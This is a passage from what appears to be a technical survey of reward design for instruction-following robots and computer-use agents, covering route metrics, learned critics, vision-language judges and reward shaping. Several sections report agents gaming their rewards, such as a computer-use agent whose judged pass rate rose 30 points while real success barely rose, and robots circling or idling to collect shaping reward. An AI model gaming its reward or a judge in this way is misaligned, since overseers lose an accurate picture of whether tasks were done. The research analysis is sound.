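CLS also has a flaw, which is that it can miss errors in the order of a route. If the recorded route goes from the hall to the kitchen and back, then to the bedroom and back, a robot that visits the bedroom first covers the same points over the same distance. Its CLS is a perfect 1, while its nDTW is 0.59, so of the two scores, only nDTW could teach the robot to visit the kitchen first. Jain and colleagues guarantee that only the recorded route gets a perfect CLS if that route never revisits a point, but R4R's joined routes can revisit points.

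Ilharco and colleagues also checked nDTW against human judgement. Nine people ranked sets of five paths on random maps by how much they would want a robot to take each path if they had told it to follow a given reference path. nDTW matched their rankings better than CLS in 162 sets and worse in 46. The raters saw paths without any instructions, so the study supports nDTW as a measure of route similarity, which is not quite the same as how well a route follows an instruction.

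### The same agent with two rewards

In both studies the agent first learned by behaviour cloning and then by reinforcement learning. The rewards were as follows:

| Study | Reward for the destination | Reward for the route |
|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | each step: metres gained towards the goal; at the end: 1 for success | only at the end: 1 for success, plus CLS |
| Ilharco and colleagues | each step: metres gained towards the goal; at the end: +1 for success, −1 for failure | each step: change in nDTW; at the end: 1 − d/3 for a stop d metres from the goal, if d is within 3 |

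Without discounting, the step-by-step changes in nDTW add up to the nDTW of the complete path minus the starting value. Ilharco and colleagues' agent therefore received a whole-trajectory score in parts, spread over its steps. Jain and colleagues' agent had to learn from a single reward, and adding step-by-step improvements in CLS made no noticeable difference. Cloning had probably made it easier to learn from a single reward, since the agent did not start from random behaviour.

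The results for unseen buildings, in percent, are:

| Dataset and study | Reward | Success | SPL | CLS | nDTW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room-to-Room, Jain | destination | 41.1 | 32.7 | 47.4 | – |
| | route | 40.8 | 35.1 | 50.9 | – |
| Room-to-Room, Ilharco | destination | 43.7 | 38.4 | 53.5 | 54.4 |
| | route | 44.4 | 41.4 | 57.5 | 58.3 |
| R4R, Jain | destination | 28.6 | 10.2 | 20.4 | – |
| | route | 26.1 | 7.7 | 34.6 | – |
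| R4R, Ilharco | destination | 28.7 | 15.0 | 33.4 | 26.9 |
| | route | 28.5 | 21.4 | 35.4 | 30.4 |

On Room-to-Room, the choice of reward made little difference, as expected. On R4R, Jain and colleagues' route reward raised CLS by 14 points but lowered the success rate by 2.5 points. The agent rewarded for reaching the destination walked 32.5 metres on average and had a lower CLS than a random walk, which scored 22.3%.

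Jain and colleagues then gave the trained agents only the last five tokens (roughly words) of each R4R instruction. The destination-rewarded agent's CLS stayed at 20.4%, so the rest of the instruction had not been helping it stay on the route. The route-rewarded agent's CLS fell from 34.6% to 25.3%. This is the clearest evidence in either study that rewarding the route makes an agent use more of the instruction.

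The size of the benefit is much less certain. Ilharco and colleagues found a gain of only 2 points in CLS and 3.5 in nDTW. Their destination-rewarded agent succeeded as often as Jain and colleagues' did, but its CLS was already 33.4%. The two studies used separate implementations and slightly different rewards, and neither explains why the baselines differ so much.

SPL moved in opposite directions in the two studies. In Ilharco and colleagues' experiment, it rose from 15.0% to 21.4% while success stayed the same. They attribute the rise solely to the route-rewarded agent's paths being closer in length to the recorded ones, whether or not they went through the same rooms. SPL can't measure how faithfully an agent follows instructions on R4R, since an agent that followed an average R4R route exactly would score only about 50%.

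On R4R, SDTW rose from 11.4% with the destination reward to 12.6% with the route reward. Dividing these figures by the success rates gives an average nDTW among successful attempts of 0.40 and 0.44. On Room-to-Room, the averages are 0.83 and 0.86. So even when the route-rewarded agent reached the end of a bent R4R route, it had usually strayed far from the route.

CLS and nDTW are formulas, not learned discriminators. They compare two paths without using the instruction, so someone must record a correct route for every training instruction. These experiments show that rewarding an agent for its route can change what it learns, but they don't show whether a discriminator could learn to provide such a reward from language.

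### Steering back to the described route

A recorded route can also guide an agent without any reward. *Language-Aligned Waypoint (LAW) Supervision for Vision-and-Language Navigation in Continuous Environments* (Raychaudhuri, Wani and colleagues, 2021) uses a version of Room-to-Room in which the agent moves in 25-centimetre steps instead of jumping between viewpoints. Earlier agents in this setting learned by imitating a teacher that always pointed along the shortest path to the goal. The paper's teacher instead points to the nearest waypoint on the recorded route.

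In unseen buildings, success rose from 29% to 35% and nDTW from 50% to 54%. The agent also passed within half a metre of 47% of the waypoints, up from 41%. Using two waypoints worked almost as well as using six.

These gains came even though only about 6% of the recorded routes differ much from the shortest path. The two teachers also disagree whenever the agent gets lost. From the wrong room, the shortest way to the goal may pass none of the landmarks in the instruction, whereas returning to the recorded route brings them back into view. The advantage was largest on episodes where the recorded route was least direct.

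### A critic that reads the trajectory

A learned reward for the whole route appeared in the same year as CLS. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforced Cross-Modal Matching and Self-Supervised Imitation Learning for Vision-Language Navigation*, trained a *matching critic*, a network that reads a trajectory and predicts the words of the instruction. Its reward is the probability it gives to the actual instruction, adjusted for length:

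R(c, τ) = p(c | τ)

The critic scores the given instruction by how likely its words are, given the route the robot took. The word "kitchen" should be likely if the robot walked through the kitchen, but not if it went straight to the bedroom. LangGoalIRL's generator also maps routes to text, but it writes new instructions instead of scoring the given one. Unlike CLS, the critic needs no recorded route when it scores an attempt. It learns from human demonstrations first and stays fixed while the agent trains.

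Wang and colleagues added this reward to one for reaching the destination. In unseen buildings, the agent succeeded in 42.5% of attempts with the critic and 40.6% without it. The critic made no real difference in familiar buildings.

The critic had a larger effect when used alone. Wang and colleagues let the agent practise in the unseen buildings without demonstrations or known destinations. The agent tried each instruction several times, the critic picked the attempt that best explained the instruction, and the agent learned to imitate it. Success rose to 61.3%, and the average path shrank from 14.8 to 9.1 metres. The comparison favours the method because the agent had practised in the test buildings, but the feedback came entirely from a learned judgement of whole trajectories.

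One weakness is that a path can explain most of an instruction but miss the part that decides success. In one pair of examples, an agent that climbed the stairs and stopped in the right place earned 0.53, while another that was told to wait in the laundry room earned 0.54 although it stopped 5.5 metres away. Scores for different instructions aren't strictly comparable, because some sentences are easier to predict than others. A fixed critic can also be exploited in the same way as a frozen classifier.

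Wang and colleagues tested their agent only on Room-to-Room's direct routes. Jain and colleagues rebuilt the same agent for R4R but left out the critic's reward, so neither study shows whether that reward would keep an agent on a route that bends.

Researchers have also used a discriminator to clean training data. *Vision-Language Navigation* (2021), a survey, describes one that predicts how well an instruction explains its path. The discriminator scored only a small share of a set of machine-generated instruction-path pairs as good matches.

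### When another route is just as good

A recorded path may be only one of many ways to carry out an instruction. If the instruction is "go to the bedroom", a reward based on nDTW penalises every route except the recorded one. *EmbodiedWorld-200K* (2026) acknowledges this problem and reports nDTW alongside the error at the end point, which does not depend on the route taken. Jain and colleagues deliberately chose a score that only the recorded path could maximise.

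nDTW penalises small deviations only mildly. A robot that stays half a metre to one side of the recorded route throughout scores about exp(−0.5 / 3) = 0.85. A more serious problem is that nDTW measures distance, while instructions are mostly about rooms and landmarks. In the earlier example, a robot that visits the kitchen but passes each of the three points at a distance of 1.33 metres scores 0.64, the same as the robot that skipped the kitchen. Similarly, one step through the bedroom door violates "without entering the bedroom" but may barely change the score.

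Self-correction is another case where nDTW and obedience can differ. In *GPT-6-Astra Lights Up Embodied Navigation*, Dai, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested a general-purpose model without any navigation training. One instruction led from a kitchen through a small living area to a bedroom on the left. The model entered another bedroom first, returned to the kitchen when the route didn't match, and then completed the described sequence. It stopped 0.7 metres from the goal with an nDTW of 27.5%. Whether that counts as following the instruction depends on why the person gave it. The detour would be harmless in an empty flat, but not if someone was asleep in the first bedroom.

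The objection is therefore strongest when the instruction leaves the route open. If the instruction names rooms in order, a reward machine could accept every path that visits them in that order and reject the shortcut, but it would need a reliable detector for each room.

### Navigation rewards since 2025

*A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) includes nDTW and SDTW among its measures, but many recent agents train on something simpler. Most of the recent results come from R2R-CE and RxR-CE, two benchmarks with continuous movement based on Room-to-Room and Room-Across-Room. Routes in RxR-CE are longer than those in R2R-CE and often aren't the shortest path to the goal.

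Some rewards still use the recorded route. *VLN-R1* (2025) rewards the agent for predicting the recorded next actions, giving less weight to later ones. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) combines closeness to the recorded trajectory with a learned verifier's judgements of consistency.

In *ETP-R1*, Ye, Mao and colleagues (2025) use a different reward for each benchmark. On R2R-CE, the reward combines success, SPL and the final distance from the goal. On RxR-CE, it combines nDTW, SDTW, the final distance, and a version of SPL that uses the recorded route's length in place of the shortest distance. They explain that ordinary SPL would encourage the agent to take shortcuts that go against the instruction.

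Other agents are trained with rewards based on the destination. *Trajectory-Diversity-Driven Robust Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) rewards closeness to the goal and subtracts a penalty for walking further than the shortest path, which would discourage the agent from following any instruction to take a longer route. *Embodied-Navigator* (2026) gives rewards at each step for, among other things, approaching the target and avoiding collisions. *Robostral Navigate* (2026), from the company Mistral, bases its reward only on the final distance from the goal, and treats all distances under 2 metres as equal so that the agent gains nothing from small adjustments near the target.

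Hong, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *SimpleVLN*, go furthest: their agent earns 1 for stopping within 3 metres of the goal and 0 otherwise. The table gives results in unseen buildings, in percent:

| System | Reward | R2R-CE success | RxR-CE success | RxR-CE nDTW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ETP-R1* | destination on R2R-CE, mostly route on RxR-CE | 65 | 59.9 | 65.3 |
| *Robostral Navigate* | final distance | 77.4 | 75.1 | not reported |
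| *SimpleVLN* (largest model) | success only | 76.7 | 80.1 | 79.8 |

GPT-6-Astra, with no navigation reward, reached 81.3% success and 74.0% nDTW on a sample of 100 R2R-CE episodes. The systems in the table differ in size, cameras and training data, so their scores can't be used to rank the rewards.

Reinforcement learning with the success-only reward raised the largest *SimpleVLN* model's success on RxR-CE from 64.0% to 80.1%, and its nDTW from 67.0% to 79.8%. An agent can thus move closer to the described route without being rewarded for it. This is partly because an attempt that ends in the wrong place usually has a low nDTW too, so more successes raise the average. The agent had also learned from recorded routes before reinforcement learning began, and in an unfamiliar building the described route is its best clue to where the destination is. The 2019 agents could not read instructions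 well enough to benefit much from that clue, which may be why a destination reward worked so badly for them on R4R.

Ye and colleagues' route reward, by comparison, raised nDTW on RxR-CE only from 63.8% to 65.3%. Dividing SDTW by the success rate again gives an average nDTW among successful attempts of 0.83 before reinforcement learning and 0.84 after. Most successful attempts may already have been close to the route, leaving little room for improvement.

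Success rate still doesn't determine how closely an agent follows the reference route, which nDTW measures. On RxR-CE, the same kind of reward raised the success rates of two mid-sized *SimpleVLN* models by 11.7 and 12.2 points, but raised their nDTW by 5.0 and 11.2 points. Among the other agents that Hong and colleagues list, CorrectNav has a lower success rate than the best version of Qwen-RobotNav (69.3% against 76.5%) but a higher nDTW (75.2% against 72.5%).

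Hong and colleagues also tried multiplying the success reward by the ratio of the recorded route's length to the agent's path length. This did slightly worse than the success reward alone on both benchmarks, with an nDTW of 67.3% instead of 68.4% on RxR-CE. The added ratio depends on the length of the agent's path but not on where it goes. They did not train with nDTW itself, so the 2019 comparison has not been repeated on an agent as capable as theirs. RxR-CE would also be a less demanding test than R4R, where routes average twice the length of the shortest path.

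## Can vision-language models judge how a task was done?

CLS and nDTW can score a route only if someone has recorded the correct one. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, needs only the instruction and pictures of the attempt. Robotics researchers now often use such a model instead of training a discriminator from scratch, and ask it after the attempt whether the attempt succeeded.

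A vision-language model can judge the route, order or manner of a task only if its input shows errors in them and its training labels or prompt count those errors as failures. Even a model that receives the complete video can have learned to grade only the outcome.

### Drawing the path on the last image

*MotIF* keeps the final image, the usual basis for judging success in robotics, but draws the robot's path on it. The path is a line that follows one point, on the gripper or on the object it moves, shifting from white to green and ending in a red circle. The researchers fine-tuned LLaVA, an open vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, to decide whether such a picture matches a task and a description of the motion, such as "make a detour to the right of the long table".

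The MotIF-1K dataset contains 653 demonstrations by people and 369 by robots. It covers 13 kinds of task, including stirring, brushing hair and delivering a drink outdoors, with two to five motions for each. The model trained on all the human demonstrations and 100 of the robot ones. Each demonstration came with its true description and ten false ones.

On 134 robot attempts kept for testing, the model's precision (the share of accepted descriptions that were true) was 0.95 and its recall (the share of true descriptions it accepted) was 0.89. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4V had a precision of 0.25 and a recall of 0.54, GPT-4o 0.21 and 0.57, and Gemini 1.5 Pro 0.24 and 0.22. A judge that accepted every description would have a precision of 0.09. All three general models date from 2024 or earlier, so the gap may be smaller today.

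The researchers also fine-tuned the same model on other inputs. These are the test results:

| Input | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Last image only | 0.97 | 0.79 |
| 2 frames in one picture | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| 4 frames in one picture | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| 9 frames in one picture | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| Last image with the paths of many points | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| Last image with the path of one point | 0.95 | 0.89 |

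The drawn path raised recall by 10 points, or about 13 of the 134 attempts, compared with using the last image alone. Extra frames helped less consistently, probably because fitting several into one picture shrinks each one.

Models did surprisingly well with only the last image, even though the dataset was built around motions that it can't show. This is probably because the false descriptions for each attempt were the ten least similar to the true one. If the true description is about stirring, a false one might mention a detour round a manhole, and a picture of a pot is enough to reject it. The test is therefore weaker evidence than it seems of whether models can tell apart two routes to the same spot.

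A drawn path also leaves out information. The researchers acknowledge that a flat picture can't capture every three-dimensional motion, so a cup that passes above a laptop may look like one that slides into it. The line doesn't show force. Its colours give the order of the points but not the time between them, so "slowly" and "quickly" can produce the same picture. Repeated strokes may overlap, which makes them hard to count. Since the line follows a single point, it can't show events elsewhere, such as when somebody closed the window.

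### A whole attempt, graded by its outcome

Chen (2026) fine-tuned RoboJev, an open vision-language model with 27 billion parameters, on 52,598 attempts from many sources. The model takes the instruction, ten evenly spaced frames from the main camera and the final frame from any other camera, and returns the probability that the attempt succeeded.

On 268 held-out attempts by the SO-101, a low-cost robot arm, RoboJev reached a balanced accuracy of 95.2%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on successes and the accuracy on failures, so guessing gives 50%. The model RoboJev started from reached 88.1% with the same images. The extra training did not improve accuracy on attempts from other laboratories and robots, where RoboJev scored 78.2% and the starting model 79.4%.

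An attempt counts as a success here if the robot has completed the instruction by the end. Dropped objects, wrong placements, unfinished attempts and wrong tasks all count as failures. In principle an instruction could include "slowly" or "after closing the window", but Chen did not test manner or order separately. The artificial failures in the training data are either successful videos cut short or videos paired with the wrong instruction. The model can learn from these to recognise an unfinished task or a different task, but not the right task done carelessly or in the wrong order.

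The judge that Lee and colleagues trained in *RoboReward* has the same limit. It receives the full video and gives a grade from 1 to 5, but every grade describes the final state. A 5 means the final state meets all the requirements, so a robot that swings the cup past a child's head before setting it down neatly would meet the definition of a 5.

### What the extra frames are good for

Seeing more of the attempt helps even when only the outcome counts. When Chen gave RoboJev only the final frame, it ranked a random success above a random failure 77.6% of the time on the unfamiliar robots, compared with 89.0% when it had ten frames. Going from four frames to ten made less difference, improving the starting model from 88.0% to 90.0%, though the wording of the prompt also changed.

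Vision-language models can judge many outcomes from images of only the start and end of an attempt. *FailBench* tested 13 judges on 2,197 robot attempts from 14 sources, two of which provide only these images. Gemini 3 Flash, the best judge on average, had a balanced accuracy of 0.84 and 0.79 on those two sources and 0.77 overall. The tasks differ between sources, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

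Evenly spaced frames can miss the route a robot took or the manner in which it did the task. Ten frames from a one-minute attempt are 6.7 seconds apart, so if a robot crosses a corner of the bedroom in four seconds, there is about a 40% chance that no frame shows it there. Chen warns that sparse frames can also miss a spill or a brief contact. An agent trained on the verdicts would get more reward for crossings that fell between frames than for those that a frame showed. Adding frames narrows the gaps but makes each verdict more expensive. With ten frames, RoboJev takes about 0.26 seconds per verdict on one H100 processor, which costs roughly 19 cents per thousand verdicts, excluding the cost of handling the video.

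Studies of agents that operate computers have more directly compared judging from the last screenshot with judging from the full record. *SEAgent* (2025) tested judges with both inputs and argues for considering the entire trajectory. *AgentHorizon* (2026) illustrates why with a 195-step attempt where the agent draws a shape incorrectly, then recolours and exports it as requested, so the attempt looks successful unless the judge checks the drawing step. But more screenshots can distract a judge. In *SeekJudge*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took 123 attempts that could each be judged from a single screenshot, and always included that screenshot. As they added others from the same attempt, the judge's precision fell from 56% to 45%, while its recall rose slightly. Adding meaningless images of the same size did not have this effect, so the competing content lowered precision, not the length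 of the input. Their judge works from a written summary of every step and looks up one screenshot at a time when it needs a detail.

### Finding faults in successful attempts

When an instruction states a route or manner, a judge can check whether the attempt followed it. Unstated limits are harder to check because nobody has listed what to look for. In *Task Success is not Enough*, Guan, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested whether a general model could work out what to look for itself. Such a model, which they call a *behaviour critic*, watches an attempt that reached its goal and describes anything undesirable, such as handing over scissors with the point towards the person.

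One benchmark contains 175 videos of 51 household tasks, mostly performed with a hand-held grabber that looks like a robot's gripper. The videos are arranged into 114 test cases. Each case pairs flawed videos with a satisfactory one. GPT-4V received up to 30 frames per video. It found 69% of the faults that people had marked, and 62% of its criticisms were valid.

Its main weakness was in judging the good videos. It rated only 6% of them as free of faults, and the faults it reported in the rest were usually events that had not happened. Such verdicts would be almost useless as a reward, since they would penalise careful and careless attempts alike.

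GPT-4V's errors came more from misperceiving the video than from not knowing what people dislike. Given a written account instead of the video, GPT-4 found and explained the fault in 110 of the 114 cases. In another test, people told GPT-4V which of the events it had criticised were absent from the video. The share of valid criticisms rose to 98%, and it now passed 98% of the good videos, but the share of flawed videos in which it noticed a problem fell from 93% to 78%. Because people stood in for a perfect detector, these results are an upper limit for a system that has to check the events itself.

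GPT-4V was better at comparing two attempts than at judging one. Given a good and a flawed video of the same task, it picked the good one 96% of the time. But when both were good or both were flawed, it reported a difference that didn't exist. Such comparisons could help choose between candidate plans, but they can't determine when a robot should stop improving.

Guan and colleagues also fed the criticisms to a language model that wrote control programs for a real robot arm, and the arm then repeated the task. This corrected some faults in five tabletop tasks. In one failure, the robot lifted a spoon from a jar and dripped pasta sauce on the counter. The critic identified the drips but not their cause, so the rewritten program moved the spoon along a different path but still didn't wait for the sauce to run off.

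These error rates come from a January 2024 model and are a poor guide to current models. The test is still useful because it includes good attempts as well as flawed ones, since a critic that objects to everything would score very well on flawed videos alone.

### Where the verdicts go wrong

Vision-language models make systematic errors even when they judge only the outcome of a task. The judges in *FailBench* did well when success depended on which object had moved and badly when it depended on contact. On assembly tasks, where a part may stop just short of its socket, none exceeded a balanced accuracy of 0.60. Cropping the video to the region that decides the outcome raised the best judge's average by 2.3 points but did not solve the problem with contact.

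The researchers also read the written reasoning of one judge, Gemma 4, and found that it tended to report success when the evidence was unclear. In one case, it counted a bolt as inserted after the robot had carried it to the hole and turned it halfway. In another, it reported that the robot had succeeded when one camera made some grapes appear to be inside the gripper but two others showed them on the table. Judging from video risks errors like the one with the bolt, because a robot can get credit for motion that looks right without achieving the result.

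GPT-5, by contrast, erred toward strictness in a check by *OSCAR* (2026), which uses it to score simulated robot videos. On 100 real recordings, half of them successes, it agreed with the human label 78 times. It rejected 90% of the failures but accepted only 66% of the successes. *OSCAR* prompted it to accept only tasks completed fully as described, which may have contributed to its strictness.

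Newer general models are more accurate. The best judge in *FailBench* had a balanced accuracy of 78% on attempts from ArmnetBench, a collection of SO-101 trials. GPT-6 Astra reached 93% on Chen's selection from the same collection, using only four frames. The two samples differ, but not obviously by enough to explain the gap.

Specialised training has been less dependable. The larger judge that Lee and colleagues trained was off by an average of 0.67 grades on their own benchmark, compared with 0.89 for the model it started from. On *FailBench*, the trained judge did worse than the original, with a balanced accuracy of 0.62 compared with 0.68. All five specialised judges that the study could compare with their starting models did worse, two of them by a negligible margin.

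### Training an agent on the verdicts

A judge's accuracy on a balanced test doesn't directly show how well it will work as a reward. Suppose a robot succeeds in 5% of its attempts and the judge has GPT-5's error rates from the *OSCAR* check. Out of 1,000 attempts, the judge rewards 33 of the 50 successes and 95 of the 950 failures. Nearly three quarters of the rewards go to failures, although 87% of the attempts it accepted on the balanced test were real successes.

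Training can survive this if the errors are random. A way of acting that succeeds with probability p earns, on average,

0.66p + 0.10(1 − p) = 0.10 + 0.56p

This rises with p, so the best behaviour still earns the most, and the errors only make learning slower. Errors concentrated on one behaviour are more dangerous. If the judge accepts one particular kind of failure 90% of the time, that failure earns 0.90 on average, while perfect obedience earns 0.66, so the agent does best by failing in that way. Luo and colleagues' robots, which learned to open the wrong drawer, are an example of this problem.

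Lee and colleagues trained a real robot arm on their judge's grade at the end of each attempt. The arm had to move a toy monkey onto a towel in one task and open a drawer in the other. The figures are success rates over 20 trials, in percent:

| Source of the reward | Monkey | Drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5 | 10 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10 | 45 |
| *RoboReward* judge | 50 | 80 |
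| Person | 75 | 90 |

The more accurate judge was also the better reward, and in the researchers' simulations a judge's accuracy correlated with the success of the policy trained on it (r = 0.83). Both real tasks concern only an outcome, so they don't show whether a judge can teach a robot to act carefully. *MotIF* proposes its model as a reward for that purpose but does not train an agent with it, and Chen has not trained one on RoboJev's verdicts either.

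Some agents that operate computers are already trained on verdicts that cover only part of the trajectory. In *Adaptation of Computer Use Agents to New Software with User Manuals* (2026), the judge receives the last five screenshots and is told not to rely on the final one alone. Its yes-or-no answer is the reward.

Wan and colleagues compared three judges with the programmed checks that normally score such tasks. During training, they recorded both the judge's verdict and the programmed check's result for every attempt. One of the judges, CUAJudge, comes from *Autonomous Continual Learning for Environment Adaptation of Computer-Use Agents* (2026) and considers selected screenshots, the list of actions, and the initial and final states. The table shows how many percentage points each pass rate rose during training, and the success rate on separate test tasks, for agents built on one base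 model:

| Reward | Rise by the reward's own measure | Rise by the programmed check | Test success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmed check | 16.0 | 16.0 | 30.2 |
| SeekJudge | 13.7 | 9.5 | 31.6 |
| CUAJudge | 30.1 | 5.1 | 25.1 |
| OS-Themis | 7.9 | 5.0 | 25.6 |

Under CUAJudge, 25 of the 30 points of apparent progress did not show up in the programmed check. Some of those 25 points may be real progress, because programmed checks also make mistakes. In a separate sample of 71 attempts where such a check and a strong AI judge disagreed, a person sided with the AI judge 48 times. But the agent's low success on test tasks suggests that it had mostly learned what CUAJudge accepts.

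CUAJudge's accuracy did not predict this. With the same underlying model, it judged recorded attempts better than OS-Themis, scoring 66.7 against 59.8 on a measure that combines precision and recall. Yet during training, the pass rate according to OS-Themis rose only 2.9 points more than the pass rate according to the programmed check. CUAJudge also did not look lenient at the start of training, when its pass rate was 7 points below the programmed check's, but by the end it was 18 points above.

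SeekJudge did best of the three judges, and across both base models its agents beat those trained on the programmed checks by 3.3 points on test tasks. Its reward combines a graded score for the attempt with ratings of the individual steps. On one set of tasks, Wan and colleagues also reduced this reward to a yes-or-no verdict. Test success was 35.9% with the verdict alone, 38.8% with the full reward and 30.4% with the programmed check, so most of SeekJudge's advantage on those tasks came from the verdict.

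## Why is a terminal reward hard to learn from, and what may be added to it?

A judge that scores only finished attempts provides a *terminal reward*, a single number given only at the end. Robots that follow instructions still often learn this way. In *Prompt Driven Exploration* (2026), for instance, the robot receives 1 if its attempt completes the task and 0 otherwise. Such a reward is simple to state, but an agent that starts from scratch may learn almost nothing from it.

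### One success in a million attempts

If a task requires ten correct choices in a row, with four options each time, an agent that chooses at random succeeds with probability (1/4)¹⁰, or about once in a million attempts. At one attempt per minute, the first success would take about two years on average. Until then, every attempt earns 0, even one with nine correct choices.

*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) demonstrated this problem, known as *sparsity*, with a puzzle. The state is a row of bits, each action flips one bit, and the agent must reach a randomly chosen target row. DQN could solve the puzzle with up to 13 bits, which allow 8,192 rows. A bonus for visiting new states would not help much with 40 bits, because there are about a trillion rows.

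Even when a reward arrives, the agent has to work out which steps earned it, a problem called *credit assignment*. If a robot takes 30 steps to fetch a cup and carry it to the kitchen, but lets go a centimetre too early on the last one, all 30 steps share a score of 0, although 29 were right. *Generalizable Dense Reward for Long-Horizon Robotic Tasks* (2026) names this as a difficulty of training on success signals alone. Information about a reward can also take many updates to reach earlier steps. *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (Plappert, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2018) notes that many algorithms pass it back only one step each time they refresh their reference copy of the value estimates. A reward at step 30 then needs about 30 refreshes to influence the first choice.

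Both problems are smaller if the agent starts with some skill. A policy that gets each of the ten choices right 80% of the time completes the task in about 11% of attempts. This helps explain how *SimpleVLN*, which had already learned from recorded routes, could improve with a success-only reward. *Prompt Driven Exploration* looks for more successes by rewording the command. The reward depends only on the task, so a robot told to "pull the handle toward you" still earns 1 for opening the drawer.

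### Additions that cancel

Reward shaping, which adds intermediate rewards, can help a great deal, as it did when Fu and colleagues gave a DQN agent the regressed reward in simulated houses. But careless additions change what the agent learns to do. In a 1998 experiment, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles around its starting point (quoted in Klassen's 2016 lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*).

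Klassen reduces the problem to a line of states. Each move gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and the designer adds 3 for each move towards the goal. A move forward then earns 2 and a move back loses 1, so without discounting, an agent that shuttles back and forth for long enough earns more than one that finishes.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that one form of addition is safe. The designer chooses any function Φ(s), the *potential*, that gives each state a score. Each step from s to s′ then earns an extra

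F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

These additions do not change the best policies. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further knowledge of the environment, a designer cannot guarantee this for any other change to the reward except rescaling all of it.

The proof for a finite attempt is short. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, adds up the discounted extras from the first state s₀ to the last state s_T:

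[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The potential of every state between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the last state's potential is zero, the added rewards total −Φ(s₀) for every attempt that starts in s₀, and the agent cannot influence this number. Adding the same number to every policy's return leaves the ranking of the policies unchanged.

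For instruction (a), "put the cup on the kitchen table", let the potential be minus the number of steps still to go. The robot starts 4 steps from completion, γ is 0.99, and the step that completes the task earns 1. A step forward from the start earns an extra 0.99 × (−3) + 4 = 1.03, and the step back again earns 0.99 × (−4) + 3 = −0.96. The discounted totals are:

| Attempt | Additions | Task reward | Total |
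|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the table | 4.00 | 0.97 | 4.97 |
| One step forward, one back, then to the table | 4.00 | 0.95 | 4.95 |
| Never moves | 4.00 | 0 | 4.00 |

The robot that never moves gains no advantage from getting 0.04 at each step. Even if it stands still forever, these rewards add up to only 4, which the other robots collect as well. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against the common claim that going round in a circle earns no shaping reward. The guarantee applies to the total, so single steps in the circle can still earn something.

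Since the totals hardly differ, the benefit must come from the timing. The robot learns after its first step that it moved the right way. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proved that an agent with shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped agent whose initial value estimates include the potential. Shaping is thus a first guess about which states are good. Klassen points out that the ideal guess is the true value of each state, because the agent then has almost nothing left to learn.

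A poor choice of potential doesn't change the best policy, but it can slow learning. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that the benefit of shaping also depends on the agent's initial value estimates and the size of the task reward, and that adding a constant to the potential can increase this benefit. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) takes its potential from a vision-language model. The best policy stays the same if the model makes errors or the potential changes during training, provided that the potential is always zero at the end of each episode.

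### Why the end potential must be zero

Grześ gives an example with two possible endings. The right one has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, while the wrong one has no reward and a potential of 1,000. With γ = 0.99, the shaped reward for the final step is 109.9 at the right ending and 990 at the wrong one, ignoring the previous state's potential, which is the same for both. The agent prefers the wrong ending whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

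A time limit can also end an attempt, wherever the robot is. With the same cup potential and no discounting, a robot that always stops one step short earns −1 + 4 = 3. Another robot completes the task in a fifth of its attempts and never leaves its starting point in the rest, so it averages 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 0 = 1. The robot that never succeeds therefore earns more shaped reward. If the designer sets the potential to zero wherever an attempt stops, the first robot earns 4 and the second averages 4.2, so the robot that sometimes succeeds earns more.

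The drawback of this rule is that all failures from the same start again have equal total reward. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) therefore drops the rule to speed up learning, even though this may change the best policy.

### Waiting beside the table

A designer may be tempted to pay the closeness score itself at each step, instead of its change. Suppose the score is 0.9 when the robot holds the cup just above the table, and placing the cup earns 1 and ends the attempt. With γ = 0.99, holding the cup there for 30 steps earns

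0.9 × (1 + 0.99 + … + 0.99²⁹) = 0.9 × 26.0 = 23.4

The robot therefore gets far more reward by waiting than by finishing. Without a time limit, waiting is worth 90, so the reward for finishing would have to exceed 90 before the robot would put the cup down. If the designer instead uses the shaping term with closeness as the potential, each step of waiting gives a reward of 0.99 × 0.9 − 0.9 = −0.009.

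Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe a similar case, in which a football robot gets extra reward for touching the ball. It stays beside the ball and touches it repeatedly, never trying to score. AGILE also gives reward at every step, but it rewards the goal state itself, and the attempt continues after the agent gets there, so staying at the goal is the same as following the instruction. The agent can still collect reward without following the instruction if the discriminator accepts a near miss that is easier to reach.

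### Adversarial rewards and the end of an attempt

Step-level adversarial rewards avoid sparsity because the discriminator scores every step by how closely it resembles the expert's. The demonstrations supply the information that a terminal reward lacks. In AIRL, the learned score takes the form of a shaped reward. Fu, Luo and Levine show that when each action has a single outcome, this score recovers the advantage, which equals the true reward plus shaping with V, the ideal potential.

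But these rewards can bias when an agent ends an attempt, a fault similar to waiting beside the table. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) traced this bias to the sign of the reward. Most implementations assign zero reward after an attempt ends. GAIL's common reward, −ln(1 − D), is always positive, so ending the attempt forgoes further reward. The alternative, ln D, is always negative, so ending the attempt avoids further penalties.

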